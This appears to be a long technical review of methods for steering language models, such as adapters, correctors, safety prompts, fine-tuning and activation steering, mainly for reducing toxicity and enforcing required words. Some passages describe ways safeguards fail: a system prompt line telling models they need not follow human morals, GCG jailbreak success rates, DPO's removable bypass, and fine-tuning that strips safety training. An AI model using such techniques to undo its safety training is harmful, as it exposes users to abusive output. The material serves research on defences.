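A developer who can't fine-tune a large model, because of the cost or because the provider keeps the weights private, can train a small model to steer it instead. In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested one such add-on, the inference-time policy adapter (IPA), on toxicity, a soft attribute, and required words, a hard constraint. On both tasks, they compared it with prompting and with fine-tuning on the same large model, GPT-3.

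### Multiplying two models' probabilities

The adapter is a complete language model with the same vocabulary as the large one. At each step, IPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for every token and rescales the products:

p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = (1/Z) · p_base(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · p_adapter(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where Z is the sum of the products over the vocabulary. For a made-up example, take the opening "My boss is a" and assume that only three words can follow.

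| Next word | Large model | Adapter | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jerk | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| genius | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.57 |
| runner | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.090 | 0.34 |

Only the ratios between the adapter's probabilities matter. An adapter that gave all three words the same probability would change nothing. This one makes "genius" ten times as probable as "jerk", so the odds between them rise tenfold, from 0.6 to 6. These ratios have no upper limit, so an adapter can bring in a required word as well as suppress an insult. The ratio must be very large, though, if the large model gives the required word a very low probability. Making a word with a probability of 0.0001 as likely as one with 0.5 takes a ratio of 5,000 to one.

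A later derivation gives a reason to expect that multiplication is enough. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) work out the ideal next-token probabilities for training on a reward r with a penalty β for moving away from the original model. Each token's ideal probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's possible completions after that token. Suppose β is 0.2 and the reward is 1 if the finished sentence contains "solar" and 0 otherwise. If 90% of completions after one token contain the word and 10% after another, the averages are about 134 and 16. A perfect adapter would therefore multiply the original odds of the first token over the second by about 8.5. A small adapter can only approximate these values because it has to predict how the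 sentence will end.

### Training with a cheap stand-in

Unlike DExperts, which trains its helper models before adding them to the large model, IPA trains its adapter while it is combined with the large model. The two models generate text together, a scoring function assigns the text a reward, and reinforcement learning updates only the adapter's weights. The adapter therefore only has to correct the large model, not write well on its own. Most of the experiments used the Quark algorithm with an adapter that started as GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The choice of algorithm mattered little when GPT-2 was the large model, as Quark and two alternatives reached average maximum toxicities between 0.125 and 0.138.

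Reinforcement learning needs many sampled outputs, and generating them all with GPT-3 would have cost too much, so Lu and colleagues replaced it during training with a smaller model that behaves similarly. They used either ordinary GPT-2 or a distilled GPT-3, which they made by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on GPT-3's outputs. They then attached the trained adapter to the real GPT-3. For required words they used only the distilled version, because ordinary GPT-2 can't do that task from an instruction.

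### Results on toxicity

The GPT-3 model in these tests was text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning probably explains why its average maximum toxicity was about half what Gehman and colleagues measured for the base model in 2020. The table shows its results on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
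| GPT-3, no examples | 0.275 | 0.197 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3, 5 examples in the prompt | 0.214 | 0.132 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3, 10 examples in the prompt | 0.208 | 0.145 | 17.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on non-toxic text (DAPT) | 0.254 | 0.176 | 20.2 |
| GPT-3 with DExperts | 0.223 | 0.112 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3 with adapter trained on GPT-2 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3 with adapter trained on distilled GPT-3 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 12.7 |

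The adapter did best by a wide margin, even when its training had involved only GPT-2. Lu and colleagues report in an appendix that five examples in the prompt reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on non-toxic text did, and raised perplexity less. In this experiment, only methods that target toxicity directly did better than in-context learning.

Prompting might have done even better. Lu and colleagues call the unmodified model "zero-shot" and write that such models struggle with requests for safe content, but they don't give the wording of any request, and the task they describe is to continue the text. The score of 0.275 may therefore come from a model that nobody had asked to avoid toxic language, which would make it a poor measure of what an instruction can do.

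The scoring also favoured the adapter, because Perspective supplied both its reward and its test score. The perplexity scores favoured it too, because they came from GPT-2 XL and the adapter was a modified GPT-2.

Human raters saw a smaller difference. They compared pairs of texts for 100 prompts. They judged the better adapter's text less toxic than untouched GPT-3's in 18% of cases and more toxic in 5%. Against the fine-tuned model, the split was 15% to 10%, and for the adapter trained on GPT-2 it was 13% to 12%. With only 100 prompts, those last two differences could easily be chance. The raters' results are compatible with Perspective's, since the automatic measure takes the worst of 25 continuations and most single continuations are harmless whichever method produced them. But they give little independent support for the claim that the adapter beats fine-tuning.

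A test on chatbot safety shows the same problem with scorers. Lu and colleagues attached an adapter to BlenderBot, an older chatbot, and rewarded it partly with a classifier's safety score. The adapted BlenderBot scored higher on that classifier than the ChatGPT of the time, 0.78 to 0.74, but human raters put ChatGPT slightly ahead, 1.60 to 1.57 on a three-point scale. When safety was the only reward, the classifier score rose to 0.85, but the replies tended towards "I don't know" and "I'm not sure".

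The GPT-2 results help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of using an add-on. DAPT brought GPT-2's average maximum toxicity down from 0.527 to 0.428, Quark to 0.196, and an adapter trained with Quark's algorithm and reward to 0.138. Most of the improvement came from switching from imitation (DAPT) to a reward (Quark), and only a little from moving the training into a separate model. That smaller gain can't be attributed to the design alone, because two GPT-2 models together have twice as many parameters as one. The study didn't include a version of GPT-3 that was itself trained on a reward, so its results can't show whether an adapter would do better.

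### Results on required words in a fixed order

For the hard constraint, Lu and colleagues made the CommonGen task harder by counting a sentence as correct only if it contained every word in the set in the order given. For dog, frisbee, catch and throw, "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it" would fail. Each model's instruction stated the words and their order. They measured fluency with a classifier trained on sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and human raters gave overall scores from 1 to 3 for 100 of the word sets.

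| Model | All-constraints success rate | Fluency | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, instruction only | 37.0% | 94.9 | 2.60 |
| GPT-3, 5 examples | 43.9% | 94.3 | – |
| GPT-3, 10 examples | 45.7% | 94.2 | – |
| GPT-3.5, instruction only | 65.2% | 95.9 | 2.90 |
| GPT-4, instruction only | 84.8% | 95.5 | 2.96 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 72.9% | 74.0 | 2.50 |
| GPT-3 with adapter | 88.5% | 92.6 | 2.88 |

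On required words, fine-tuning clearly beat examples in the prompt, the opposite of the toxicity result. Ten examples removed about a seventh of GPT-3's failures, while fine-tuning removed more than half. Lu and colleagues attribute the small gain from examples to GPT-3's difficulty with hard logical constraints. The fixed word order may be part of the reason, since a model has to build its sentence around it, but they don't report how many failures came from missing words and how many from words in the wrong place.

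The limit also came more from GPT-3 than from prompting. With an instruction alone, GPT-4 came within four points of the adapter, and human raters slightly preferred GPT-4's sentences. By 2023, a developer could get most of the adapter's benefit by switching to a newer model, and models have improved a great deal since.

Fine-tuning lowered GPT-3's fluency score from 94.9 to 74.0, and human raters gave the fine-tuned model's sentences the lowest marks of all. Lu and colleagues don't explain the drop. The training text may be the cause, because CommonGen's concepts come from captions, and a model that imitates caption-like sentences may write fragments that a grammar classifier scores low.

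The two kinds of training also had different goals. Fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to imitate sentences written by people, which happened to contain the right words in the right order. The adapter's reward was the success score multiplied by the fluency score, the same product the test measured. When success was the only reward, the adapter reached 90.8% success, but its fluency fell to 83.9. The comparison therefore shows that a reward for keeping the rule worked better than imitation, which fits the arithmetic of the two losses. It doesn't show that an adapter works better than changing the large model's weights.

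The method worked on a different large model. An adapter based on LLaMA-7B raised the success rate of LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, from 28.7% to 81.5% with no loss of fluency.

### What the adapter costs and requires

Lu and colleagues paid $156.82 to fine-tune GPT-3 on the word task and $28.59 for the GPT-3 outputs that trained the stand-in. The second figure excludes the computing time for training the stand-in and the adapter on the team's own machines. Training for all five tasks in the study took about 3,000 GPU hours. If an hour cost $0.50, the $128 saving would pay for about 256 hours, so the adapter may not have been cheaper for this one task. Its advantage would be larger for models that cost more to fine-tune, or if developers reused one adapter on several models.

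The adapter also slowed generation. GPT-2 Large took 0.08 seconds per sentence with the adapter, 0.03 without it, and 0.12 with DExperts. The extra time matters less when the large model is much bigger than the adapter. An adapter based on a reduced GPT-2, about a thousandth the size of GPT-3, lowered GPT-3's toxicity nearly as well as the full-sized one.

A more serious restriction is that IPA needs the large model's next-token probabilities at every step. Lu and colleagues say they couldn't adapt GPT-4 for this reason. Two years later, Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the same obstacle in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* and argue that providers should release the raw scores behind the probabilities. Without the scores or probabilities, an add-on can only change the text that goes into the large model or edit the text that comes out.

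### A small model that corrects drafts

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, tested the editing approach on both tasks. A generator writes a draft, and a second model, the corrector, rewrites it, up to three times in these tests. In one example, the required words were walk, park, bench, dog and sit, and the draft was "A dog sitting on a bench in a park." The corrector inserted "and a man walking a dog", which supplied the missing word, "walk".

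No collection of drafts and corrections existed for this, so Welleck and colleagues had the models produce their own:

1. The generator writes many outputs for each prompt, and a scoring function v rates them.
2. The outputs for the same prompt form pairs in which one scores higher than the other.
3. The corrector learns, with the usual cross-entropy loss, to turn the worse output of a pair into the better one.
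4. The corrector's own outputs join the pool, and the process repeats.

For a draft y and a better version y′, the chance of choosing the pair for training is proportional to

exp(a · [v(y′) − v(y)] + b · s(y, y′)),

where s measures how similar the two texts are, and a and b set the importance of improvement and similarity. Suppose two better versions both contain all the words, but one has a similarity to the draft of 0.8 and the other 0.3. With b = 4, the closer one is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen. The corrector therefore learns to make small repairs instead of starting again. Pairing by score is essential. Without it, keyword coverage on CommonGen was 91.8%, hardly better than with no corrector.

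On CommonGen, the corrector raised a fine-tuned GPT-2's coverage from 91.4% to 94.6%. When it also received a note of the missing words, such as "adding constraint word: read", coverage reached 95.9%. These figures count individual words in any order, so they aren't comparable with Lu and colleagues' success rates. If a model missed each of four words independently, 91.4% coverage would mean that about 70% of sentences were complete, and 94.6% about 80%. On a second task, turning lists of restaurant facts into sentences, coverage rose from 91.5% to 98.8%.

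Toxicity fell much further, with GPT-2's toxicity probability dropping from 0.520 to 0.026 and its average maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.171. The adapter scored 0.031 and 0.138 on the same model, so neither method was clearly better. The corrector was also trained on Perspective scores, so its results have the same bias. A version that received feedback on the kind of toxicity in each draft reached a toxicity probability of 0.020, but it also used Perspective during generation, so its score is even less independent.

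A corrector needs only the draft's text, so it can work even when nothing else from the model is available. Welleck and colleagues applied the corrector they had trained on GPT-2's drafts to larger models. Toxicity fell from 0.182 to 0.025 for GPT-3 and from 0.275 to 0.023 for an instruction-tuned GPT-3. They don't name the measure in that comparison, but the corrected values match the toxicity probability in their main test. They didn't try the required-words task with larger models.

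The corrected scores were almost the same whichever model wrote the draft, which may mean that the small model was replacing much of the text. In one published example that supports this, the draft continued a sentence about a politician's remarks with insults against a government. The correction removed the toxicity but changed the statement, having the politician dismiss a trade agreement instead. Welleck and colleagues give no fluency scores for the corrected GPT-3 texts, so it is unclear how much of the larger model's quality was preserved.

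### Add-ons since 2025

Researchers have continued to use the product rule, mostly for general helpfulness and safety. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that also process images and raises the small model's probability to a power λ, which lets a user adjust the small model's influence without retraining. In the example above, λ = 0.5 would leave "jerk" with a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.09. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related method, GenARM, which trains the small model to predict a reward for each token. The survey notes that having to train this model is the main drawback of the approach.

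Hiranandani and colleagues also used CommonGen. They trained the small model on example sentences by applying the cross-entropy loss to the product of the two models' probabilities. With Llama-3.1-8B as the large model, they measured BLEU, the overlap in short word sequences with human-written sentences. BLEU was 0.064 with either an instruction alone or three examples, and 0.267 with the add-on. The small model alone reached only 0.075, so the gain depended on both models. They didn't measure keyword coverage, and training on such sentences naturally makes a model's output resemble them more.

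A small model may be an unreliable guide at some tokens. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, studied a 4-million-parameter guide that accepts or rejects each token a larger model proposes, and found that most of its decisions were close to 50/50. Their method, TUSA, measures the guide's confidence as ln 2 minus the entropy of its decision. This is 0.005 when the guide gives its choice a probability of 55% and 0.49 when the probability is 95%. TUSA multiplies the confidence by a score for the word's rarity and follows the guide only when the product is high compared with recent tokens.

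TUSA skipped the guide at about half of tokens, and an automatic judge preferred the resulting answers overall in nearly every test. But on the three Mistral models, the judge rated these answers less harmless than answers with constant guidance in eight of nine comparisons. The largest overall gain, 15.6 points, combined a 36.2-point gain in helpfulness with a 5.5-point loss in harmlessness. Skipping the guide could therefore be a mistake for a developer who only wants to avoid toxic text.

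Other add-ons need less access to the large model. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), a small model trained to give good answers writes the first few tokens of a reply, and a large base model continues it. This works well for controlling tone, since a polite opening makes a polite continuation more likely, but it does little to ensure that a particular word appears later.

Cohen and colleagues reduce the add-on to a single list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, and add it to the model's raw scores at every step. Some commercial services let users add such a list. This is equivalent to the product rule with an adapter whose probabilities never change. The list can make a forbidden word very unlikely, but it can't change once a required word has appeared, so a bonus for "solar" would keep encouraging the word after its first use. They tested their method on mathematics and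 reasoning, not on word constraints.

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combine training with in-context learning. They train a small model, the advisor, to write advice for each request, put that advice in the large model's prompt, and reward the advisor according to the final output. The method needs only text, so it works with closed models such as GPT-5. In one test, which resembles a constraint on form, five users each wanted reviews of a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words, which the prompt didn't state. The advisor learned these preferences from the rewards alone and scored 0.94 out of 1 with GPT-4o mini, the model it had trained with. It did better than a prompt that listed every user's preference, apparently because the list required the large model to find the relevant preference as well as follow it.

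Training the large model directly still worked better than using an advisor where Asawa and colleagues could do it. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, an open model scored 31.2 on its own, 39.0 with an advisor and 42.4 after reinforcement learning. The advisor therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training.

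## Reducing toxicity by prompting and by training

A prompt lowers a model's toxicity only while the prompt is in the context. The effect of training lasts longer, at least until someone trains the model again. Researchers have compared the size of the two effects more often than they have tested whether either is still measurable after hostile text, further training or a change of toxicity scorer.

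### Instruction tuning and the prompt

As a base model, GPT-3 was no less toxic than GPT-2. OpenAI then trained it to follow instructions, using reinforcement learning based on people's rankings of model outputs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). People preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. InstructGPT also wrote less toxic text.

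InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when both were prompted to write respectful text, but more toxic when prompted to write toxic text. Training had made InstructGPT follow both kinds of instruction more closely.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) found the same pattern in later OpenAI models, up to GPT-4. It varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. On non-toxic openings, average maximum toxicity stayed below 0.13 and toxicity probability was around 1%. But a system prompt with lines such as "You do not need to align with human morals" could make the models produce toxic text again.

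A safety prompt works on an instruction-tuned model because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions, so the prompt isn't really an alternative to training. A hostile prompt works for the same reason.

### Safety prompts compared with fine-tuning

*UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with training on four base models and one chat model. Each model continued openings from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about social groups, many of them insulting by implication. It wrote 25 continuations of each opening, up to 20 tokens long, and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored them for toxicity. A short safety prompt asked for "respectful, neutral, and safe" text without harmful or biased content, and a long one listed kinds of content to avoid.

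The fine-tuning used an unusual training set. Lu and colleagues first made a deliberately toxic GPT-2 by training it on about 25,000 examples of hate speech. They then generated text by favouring tokens with a high score

s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x),

which means tokens that the ordinary GPT-2 finds more likely than the toxic one does. A token with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 is three times as likely under the ordinary model. A very rare token could have a ratio of 100 and turn the text into gibberish, so the method excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the ordinary model's first choice. The whole training set was 640 such texts of up to 256 tokens each. They read like ordinary news and travel articles.

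Such harmless text can work because the score is approximately

s(x) ≈ (θ_base − θ_toxic) · ∇ log p_base(x),

where θ stands for a model's weights and the last factor is the direction in which training on x moves them. Training on high-scoring text therefore moves the weights away from those of the toxic model.

The table shows the toxicity probability on statements about people with disabilities, a group not covered by the hate speech examples. The stronger fine-tuning used five times the learning rate of the milder one.

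| Model | No prompt | Short prompt | Long prompt | Milder fine-tuning | Stronger fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The prompts helped only OPT, while the stronger fine-tuning helped every model. Lu and colleagues suspect that base models can't interpret a safety prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the chat model didn't respond to the prompts here either. Another reason may be that the models had to continue a hostile statement, which leaves less room for a polite reply than a question does.

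On LLaMA2-7B, the stronger fine-tuning also reduced Distinct-3, a measure of output diversity, from 0.45 to 0.27, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 41.7% to 36.3%. Less diverse output by itself lowers the worst of 25 toxicity scores, so some of the improvement may come from repetition. Repetition probably doesn't explain most of it, since the long prompt reduced Distinct-3 further, to 0.18, without reducing toxicity.

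As a control, Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models at the lower learning rate on ordinary GPT-2 text, generated without any comparison with a toxic model. Toxicity on the disability statements was within 0.03 of the milder UniDetox result for all four base models. Much of the milder version's effect may therefore come from training on any bland prose rather than from the elaborate training set.

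Some conclusions also depended on the choice of classifier. For GPT-2 XL, the short prompt raised the toxicity probability from 0.41 to 0.49 according to Detoxify but lowered it from 0.26 to 0.25 according to Perspective. The large reductions from the stronger fine-tuning appeared with both classifiers.

### When a base model responds to a prompt

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that a safety prompt can work on a base model, depending on its pretraining data. They trained copies of the open model Olmo-1B on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abuse. They then tried several ways of making each copy less toxic.

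One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Its loss for one pair is

−ln σ(β · [ln(p_θ(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − ln(p_θ(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]),

where p₀ is the original model and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss starts at 0.693. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.626 if training doubles the preferred response's probability and halves the rejected one's. Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, DPO therefore also learns from text the model should avoid.

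Another method, steering, shifts the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity and leaves the weights unchanged. The table shows average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for 3,000 openings each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP).

| Method | Clean pretraining, ToxiGen | Clean pretraining, RTP | 10% 4chan, ToxiGen | 10% 4chan, RTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
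| Safety prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 29.1 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 7.1 |

Without intervention, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic than the clean model after every intervention. On the RTP openings, the prompt did not change the clean model's toxicity but nearly halved the other model's. This fits the idea that a prompt can only select among kinds of text that a model already distinguishes.

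Li and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a network has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. If toxicity shares much of its direction with a harmless concept, pushing the model away from toxicity also suppresses the harmless concept. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature overlapped less with the others when the training data contained more of it. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately from Olmo-1B's activations when its pretraining data included 4chan.

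The prompt was a specific request for text free from toxic content, while the supervised and DPO data covered general instructions and preferences. Fine-tuning would probably have done better with training data aimed at toxicity, so these figures don't establish whether prompting or training works better in general.

Adding toxic text is also less safe than it appears from the table. If a user removes the prompt or the steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the other. The benefit for steering peaked at about 10% toxic text in these small models, and Li and colleagues recommend finding the right share by experiment. Strong steering also considerably reduced the model's quality, raising its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23.

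### Fine-tuning with a toxicity penalty

The simplest training method is to remove toxic examples and fine-tune on the rest. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, point out that this teaches the model to continue clean text cleanly, but the filtered data contains no toxic openings with harmless continuations. A toxic opening can therefore still lead the model to produce toxic text.

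Their alternative adds a penalty to the usual loss. As in FUDGE, a small helper model estimates R, the probability that a text will pass a toxicity check once it is finished, and multiplying the model's own probabilities by R gives a target distribution q. FUDGE uses this product only during generation, whereas Meng and colleagues train the model towards it, by minimising

L = L_LM + λ · KL(p_θ ‖ q),

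where L_LM is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They then estimate R again for the changed model and repeat.

On RealToxicityPrompts, this lowered Llama-7B's average Perspective toxicity score from 0.315 to 0.261. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.269, and using the helper only during generation lowered it to 0.289. These scores are averages over outputs, so they aren't comparable with scores based on the most toxic of 25 outputs. Perspective also supplied the training labels.

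To measure the effect on general ability, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on equal parts of ToxiGen and Wikipedia text.

| Method | Toxic outputs on ToxiGen | MMLU | Commonsense tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 35.1% | 75.6% |
| Filtering out toxic examples | 21.9% | 34.6% | 75.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 33.6% | 73.2% |
| Helper during generation | 16.8% | 31.1% | 71.4% |
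| Penalty on all text | 13.6% | 30.4% | 71.9% |
| Penalty on ToxiGen text only | 14.2% | 33.9% | 73.6% |

Filtering hardly changed anything, as Meng and colleagues expected. In the last row, they applied the toxicity penalty only to ToxiGen text and, on Wikipedia text, penalised the model for moving away from its original predictions. This recovered most of the lost ability with little increase in toxicity. Falcon-7B showed the same pattern.

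Average scores like these can hide losses that fall mainly on particular groups. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that detoxification made models worse at text by and about minorities. A classifier that associates a group's name with abuse will also penalise harmless sentences about that group.

Detoxification can also change the political leaning of a model's output. When Lu and colleagues ran a political classifier on their training texts, it labelled 44.6% left-leaning and 30.2% right-leaning, compared with 50.8% and 23.3% for ordinary GPT-2 text. They present this as a move towards balance, but a developer who only wanted fewer insults might not want it, and a toxicity score wouldn't show it.

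### Non-toxic and toxic openings

Many tests mix non-toxic and toxic openings, although the two pose different challenges for a method. *PG-CE* (Zhuang and Sun, 2025) reports separate results for each with GPT-2 Large, using 7,785 non-toxic and 2,122 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic openings | Toxicity probability, toxic openings | Perplexity, non-toxic openings |
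|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 84.2% | 11.3 |
| Self-debiasing, strongest setting | 20.3% | 65.5% | 21.1 |
| DAPT | 18.9% | 57.0% | 19.7 |
| PG-CE | 21.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| GeDi | 24.8% | 34.2% | 38.2 |
| DExperts | 10.0% | 42.2% | 32.6 |

Self-debiasing is a prompting method that gives the model a description of toxic text, then lowers the probability of words that the description makes more likely. On non-toxic openings, it came within two points of DAPT, which fine-tunes on non-toxic text, and beat GeDi. On toxic openings, it was more than eight points behind DAPT and 31 behind GeDi. The relative ranking of DExperts and GeDi also reversed between the two sets of openings.

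The Bayesian account of prompting gives a reason to expect prompts to struggle with toxic openings. Suppose that before reading the opening, a model treats polite text as 19 times as likely as abusive text, and that a safety prompt multiplies those odds by five. After a neutral opening, the prompt cuts the probability of abuse from 5% to about 1%. After an opening that is 100 times as common in abusive text as in polite text, the probability is 84% without the prompt and 51% with it. The prompt provides the same evidence in both cases, but the hostile opening is much stronger evidence of abusive text.

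PG-CE combines training and prompting. A model fine-tuned on about 87,000 examples sorts each input into one of four types, such as everyday or sensitive, and writes instructions on tone, focus and what to avoid. Those instructions then guide the model that writes the text. With GPT-2, the method reduced toxicity about as much as self-debiasing but kept perplexity close to the original model's.

With Llama 3 8B and toxic openings, PG-CE lowered toxicity probability from 15% to 7%, while the average output grew from 15 to 26 tokens. The drop is more convincing because longer outputs have more chances to include toxic text. The refusal rate is less clear because Zhuang and Sun report a drop from 12% to 5% in one place and from 9.12% to 8.05% in another.

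The absolute figures depend heavily on the set-up. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists a toxicity probability of 36.0% for DAPT on non-toxic openings, nearly twice the figure above, with the same base model. Part of the difference may come from the scorer, since Zhuang and Sun used a classifier trained to imitate Perspective.

### Steering during generation

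Niu and colleagues turned a learned prompt into a tool for suppression. They trained 100 prompt vectors on toxic comments until the prompt reliably made the model write toxic text. At each step, the model runs with and without this prompt, and the method combines the two sets of probabilities:

P = P_plain + α · (P_plain − P_toxic).

With α = 5, a token that has a probability of 0.10 without the prompt and 0.30 with it gets 0.10 − 1.00 = −0.90, which the method sets to zero. A token that has a probability of 0.10 without the prompt and 0.05 with it rises to 0.35 before rescaling. On non-toxic openings, the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large fell from 0.520 to 0.115, while perplexity rose only from 25.5 to 27.5. DExperts reached a toxicity probability of 0.128 with a perplexity of 32.4.

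This method is closely related to contrastive conditioning, but the toxic context is trained instead of written. The method worked best when both predictions came from the same model. GPT-2 XL had a toxicity probability of 0.124 with its own toxic prompt and 0.230 with one trained for the smallest GPT-2. Niu and colleagues suggest that predictions are more compatible when they come from models with the same weights.

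Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, dispense with training altogether. Their method, TIDE, adjusts the embeddings of the user's own words. It adds small random shifts Uᵢ to the embeddings X, generates a continuation for each and asks a classifier for its toxicity Φ. The direction in which toxicity rises is then approximately

g = (1/N) · Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] · Uᵢ,

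where μ sets the size of the shifts. If a shift with μ = 0.1 lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.75, it enters the average with a factor of −0.5. TIDE moves the embeddings against g and repeats until the score is below 0.5.

The adjusted embeddings still corresponded to the same words, so the prompt looked unchanged to a reader even though the model received slightly different numbers. This method controls the model through its input more precisely than any change of wording could.

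GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation out of three for 63.9% of 1,199 especially difficult RealToxicityPrompts openings. TIDE cut this share to 0.3%. RAD, which guides generation with a trained reward model, reached 6.6% at a medium setting, with somewhat higher perplexity.

The 0.3% is partly a result of the procedure, since TIDE keeps adjusting the text until Perspective's score falls below the threshold used in the test. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the texts with Detoxify, TIDE's average maximum toxicity on GPT-2 was 0.114, hardly better than RAD's 0.121. The difference was much larger on the newer Qwen3-4B, where TIDE scored 0.091 and RAD scored 0.237. They also reran every competing method because Perspective's scores change over time, which makes comparisons with older published figures less reliable.

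TIDE has to repeat its work for every prompt, because nothing it finds for one carries over to the next. With Llama 3.1 8B, it took about nine seconds per prompt on average, compared with one second for RAD. It also needs access to the model's embeddings, which rules out most commercial models.

### What training leaves in the model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but may not erase its ability to write toxic text. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues found that further pretraining on non-toxic text made GPT-2 less toxic when it wrote without a prompt, but some prompts could still make it produce abusive text. They suggested that the model might have memorised toxic text, or that such text might be harder to unlearn because it stands out.

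In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) examined how DPO works inside the network. According to Li and colleagues' summary, DPO teaches the model to bypass the mechanism that produces toxic text but leaves that mechanism in place. A simple shift of the model's internal representations can undo the bypass.

A model's ability to recognise toxicity can also change separately from its tendency to produce it. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on a dataset of comments labelled as toxic or harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's classification AUC from 0.910 to 0.966, but also raised the average toxicity of its own text from 0.315 to 0.344. With their penalty, the AUC was 0.959 and toxicity fell to 0.288. Knowledge of abusive language helps a model avoid it, which is another reason not to try to erase that knowledge completely.

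If a model can still produce toxic text, later training can make that text easier to elicit. Qi and colleagues (2023), cited by Li and colleagues, found that fine-tuning can remove much of a model's safety training even when nobody intends it. The milder version of UniDetox may be a small example. Its training text was harmless and meant to reduce toxicity, but it raised the toxicity probability of LLaMA2-7B-chat from 0.26 to 0.30. MMLU accuracy fell from 43.4% to 34.6%. Training on web-style prose probably made the chat model behave more like a base model.

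Deliberate attacks are a harder test than ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues used GCG, an automated search for a prompt that makes a model produce harmful text. It succeeded against their clean Olmo-1B 80% of the time and against the 4chan version 82% of the time. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan version. The same steering had reduced average toxicity on ordinary test openings to 7 out of 100 or less.

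Training gives developers a good default but doesn't guarantee non-toxic output. It helps when a user leaves out the safety prompt, but it doesn't reliably protect against someone who searches for a way around it or who can fine-tune the weights.

### Rewriting toxic sentences

Moderators may want to rewrite an existing abusive post rather than prevent abuse in new text. A rewrite has to preserve the original meaning, so this task suits a combination of methods. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes an entry to a competition on rewriting toxic sentences in 15 languages.

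They added LoRA adapters to Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, and trained about 65 million parameters, 0.55% of the total. The training set had roughly 18,000 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, most produced by machine translation or the model. For each sentence, the prompt also contained the three most similar training examples and instructions to find the toxic words, identify the meaning, rewrite the sentence and check the result.

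The competition multiplied three scores between 0 and 1, for non-toxicity, preserved meaning and fluency. A rewrite with 0.9, 0.85 and 0.9 gets 0.69, and one that loses the original meaning scores low even if it is perfectly non-toxic. The table shows how the score changed as Dang and D'Elia modified their system, separately for languages with and without human-written training pairs.

| System | With human-written pairs | Without |
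|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, instruction only | 0.562 | 0.514 |
| Gemma 4B with examples | 0.584 | 0.499 |
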